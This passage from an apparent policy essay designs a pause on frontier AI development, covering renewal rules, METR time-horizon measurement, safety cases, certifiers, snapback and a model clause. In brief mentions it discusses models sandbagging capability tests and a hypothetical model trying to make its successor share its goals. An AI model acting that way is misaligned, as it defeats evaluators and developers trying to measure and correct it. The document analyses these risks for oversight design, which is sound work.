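| Continue for six months, then allow one step | 30 | 102 |

The compromise always falls between the best and worst options, so it may suit a group that can't agree on which numbers are right.

### How long, and who can renew it

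The length of a pause should depend on what people plan to do during it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation, which a patient has more reason to postpone if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Testing a single model might take weeks. A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that companies wait ten days before using a new model internally, with the wait possibly rising to 90 days later. Writing rules for a whole industry could easily take a year.

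A national pause also has to fit within the time before rivals catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American pause might provide around six months, about half the AI Futures Project's estimate. A short term also forces legislators to defend the pause regularly, as the Swiss had to. But companies can wait out a short pause with their staff and plans intact.

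The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a long first term can become permanent. Its members promise not to spread nuclear weapons, and those without them promise not to acquire them. Italy and some other countries objected to binding themselves forever, so the negotiators gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years from 1970. A conference would then decide, by a majority of all members, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but the text included no option to let the treaty end.

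In May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent without a formal vote, because a majority clearly supported doing so. In return, the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews and a set of disarmament goals, including a treaty by 1996 to ban nuclear tests. Countries without nuclear weapons had used the approaching deadline to win those promises. Once the treaty was permanent, they no longer had a deadline to use, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

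Under the majority rule, a few governments could not end the treaty by holding out, as Brazil and Turkey could end the WTO's ban on digital duties. Listing the options in advance also narrowed the argument about how long the treaty should last. People drafting an AI pause could go further and allow only one option, such as another six months. A later legislature could still make the pause permanent, but only by openly changing the law.

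The number of votes required can determine whether a ban continues, as in the earlier example of a 100-member body. Drafters could start with a simple majority and raise the threshold with each renewal, say to 60% the second time, so that a long pause needs broader support. But the danger may not fall as the threshold rises.

### Measuring what AI can do

The same measurement can start a pause or end one. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it, and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would all resume only after analysing the problem, adding safeguards and reaching set safety thresholds.

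Supporters of conditional pauses like this one argue that researchers would have more capable models to study by the time a pause began. A conditional pause may also be easier to agree on, because nobody has to stop until a test shows danger. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought laboratories should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The hardest question is how dangerous is sufficient, and Alaga and Schuett set no thresholds. They also do not define how alike two models must be to count as similar. They warn that competitors who agree to stop work together could break antitrust law. An auditor who works for several companies might reduce that problem by telling the others when a test shows danger at one of them.

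A pause could be triggered by a model's time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR employee Cotra (2026), METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law paused development once a model reached 24 hours, this model could have been far below the limit or at nearly three times the limit.

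The range was so wide partly because the model could already do most of the tasks. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Harder tasks would help narrow the range, but they are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost over $1 million.

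Changing the tasks can also change the result. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 with a new set of tasks. A company near a legal limit could reasonably ask which set applied.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons measured in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even an accurate horizon would be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Legislators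 who allowed "ten times the current level" would therefore not know how much progress they had permitted.

In November 2026 METR published results from longer and more varied tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. At that pace, the longest horizon would grow by nearly 80% between quarterly tests.

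Those 27 hours apply to tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A pause triggered by coding ability could therefore begin much earlier than one triggered by research judgment, so legislators would have to decide which ability worries them.

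Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* depends less on any one set of tasks because it combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators could use a similar index to adjust how much computing power companies may use for new models. But an overall score can hide a specific danger, since a model could be average at most things and excellent at hacking. Companies can also train their models to do well on public benchmarks, so the group would add private ones.

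A capability limit would give companies, which normally want high scores, a reason to train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR looked for deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5 by using AI to review the model's reasoning, but its confidence also rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

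Drafters can allow for bad measurements by setting the limit well below the level they fear. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react if it cheated. The margin for AI would have to be wider, because each better model can speed up work on the next.

### Arguing that a system is safe

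A capability limit can show that a model might be dangerous, but not whether its developer can control it. To assess control, regulators could require a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. The developer might argue, for example, that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack without help and that monitoring would stop anyone who tried to use it for one. The developer would have to give evidence for each claim.

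Safety cases reward companies for reducing risk instead of just waiting. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model share its own goals. A slowdown would give the company more time, but the AI Futures Project points out that the company needs to withdraw the model and fix the problem. Under a safety-case rule, the company could not continue until it had done so.

The company writing the argument wants permission to continue, so it has an incentive to present the evidence favourably. The argument can also go out of date when the company gives the model new tools or users find new ways to prompt it, so someone has to decide which changes require a new one. The AI Futures Project adds that companies might concentrate on passing the next assessment and neglect research with longer-term benefits. Because assessors have to use judgment, a government could also use the process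 to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a computing limit that applied to everyone.

These tools work better together. A computing limit can determine which models need approval, capability tests can identify the dangers a safety case must address, and the safety case can determine whether work resumes.

### Choosing the certifier

The certifier needs access to the company's internal information. In 2026 METR had deep access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI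 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports these removals and says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them, particularly to anyone who wants AI to slow down, but it means outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. If a pause depended on such an assessment, at least some officials would need to read the full version.

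The parties to a pause might still disagree about what its conditions meant. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, defined as roughly twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. The disagreement lasted only days and no pause depended on it, but if one had, the company would have had a strong reason to put off saying that it had met the threshold.

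Developers know their systems best but have the most to gain from a favourable assessment. A regulator is easier to hold accountable, though a president who wants faster or slower progress can replace its leaders. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they may soften their findings if they need the company to invite them back. The AI Futures Project would use several assessors and average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. It would also help if companies could not choose their assessors or pay them directly.

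Even a good certifier can't end a pause if the condition for ending it depends on someone else, as it does in California's nuclear freeze. The safety standard should therefore require only things that developers and regulators can do themselves.

### Resuming in steps, with a way back

Raising the computing limit in steps would make a restart safer, but it would also require more decisions, any of which could stall. If a step turned out to be a mistake, lowering the limit again would normally require a new agreement, and the companies that had benefited would oppose it.

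The Iran deal addressed this problem with a mechanism called snapback. When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any such proposal. The negotiators therefore had the council vote on continuing the relief instead. If a country in the deal reported "significant non-performance", the council had to hold this vote within 30 days, according to the resolution reprinted in the United Nations' *7488th Meeting (AM)*. Without a successful vote, the sanctions would return, so a veto could only help to bring them back. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", Sievers and Daws write in an update to their handbook on council procedure.

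The whole arrangement, including snapback, was due to expire in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August. The approaching end date probably affected the timing, because they would soon have lost the power to act. Britain said it had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned seriously to talks. On 19 September a proposal to continue the relief got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later a proposal to extend the relief failed by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

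Russia, China and Iran maintain that the sanctions never legally returned and that the council's role ended in October 2025, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). By September 2026 the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Although the sanctions had returned without a vote in favour, the panel meant to monitor them needed one. A proposal to extend the panel's mandate then won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

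An AI treaty could use the same device after each increase in the computing limit. If a member reported a serious violation, the old limit would return unless the others voted to keep the new one. The inspectors' budget and mandate would have to continue by default too. A country that had fallen behind might abuse the device to hold back its rivals, so the treaty would need to define a serious violation fairly narrowly.

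It would also need a rule for models that companies had already trained under the higher limit. The Iran resolution protected contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions returned. Protecting models the same way would reward any company that rushed to finish one before the old limit came back.

### A model clause

The clause below combines these choices in a 12-month national pause. The council is the deciding body, and the three assessors are independent evaluators with access to the companies. An annex contains the computing limit and the safety standard, and legislators would have to finish it before the pause began.

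1. For 12 months, no developer may train a model with more computing power than the limit allows.
2. By the end of month 9, the assessors publish their findings on whether developers meet the safety standard. If at least two find that they do, the limit doubles at the end of month 12 and every six months afterwards, as long as two assessors still agree. The council can stop an increase only by a two-thirds vote.
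3. If the assessors do not find that developers meet the standard, the council may extend the pause by six months at a time or end it. Either decision needs a majority of all members and published reasons.
4. If the council makes no decision, the pause continues for six months. The limit then doubles once and stays there until two assessors find that developers meet the standard or the council decides otherwise.
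5. If two assessors find that a foreign developer has trained a model above the limit, the limit rises to the size of that model after 30 days, unless a majority of the council votes against it.
6. If an assessor reports a serious accident or violation after an increase, the previous limit returns after 30 days, unless two thirds of the council vote to keep the higher one. Developers may not use models they trained above the restored limit until the assessors approve them.

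If the pause begins in January and two of the three assessors find in September that developers meet the standard, companies can train models with up to twice the old limit from the following January. Council members who oppose AI on other grounds can't extend the pause unless they have two thirds of the votes. The main weakness is that the standard would be at least a year old by then, and the assessors might be worried about a danger it doesn't mention. They could publish that concern, but only the council could act on it.

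Now suppose the assessors find that developers do not meet the standard. Four of the council's ten members want to extend the pause, four want to end it and two abstain, so neither side has the six votes it needs. The pause continues until the end of June, and then the limit doubles once. Neither side gets what it wants by refusing to compromise, which gives both a reason to negotiate. But companies could then train larger models even though the assessors had found their safety measures inadequate. For anyone who thinks a premature restart would be catastrophic, deleting the second sentence of paragraph 4 is worth the risk of a very long pause.

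In the third situation, China has informally matched the American pause, but in May two assessors find that a Chinese company has trained a model at four times the limit. The council has 30 days to decide whether to keep the limit. If it can't agree, American companies may train models up to the size of the Chinese one. This is milder than the rule in the 1992 nuclear testing law, under which a single foreign test lifted the whole ban. The council might well keep the limit, since one large model would not necessarily put China ahead.

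American companies that wanted to restart would have a reason to exaggerate what their rivals were doing, so the clause has the assessors make the finding. The assessors would need access to intelligence reports, and even then they might not be able to tell what a foreign data centre was being used for. In that case the limit would stay where it was, and the council would have to decide whether to trust China without knowing if it had stopped.
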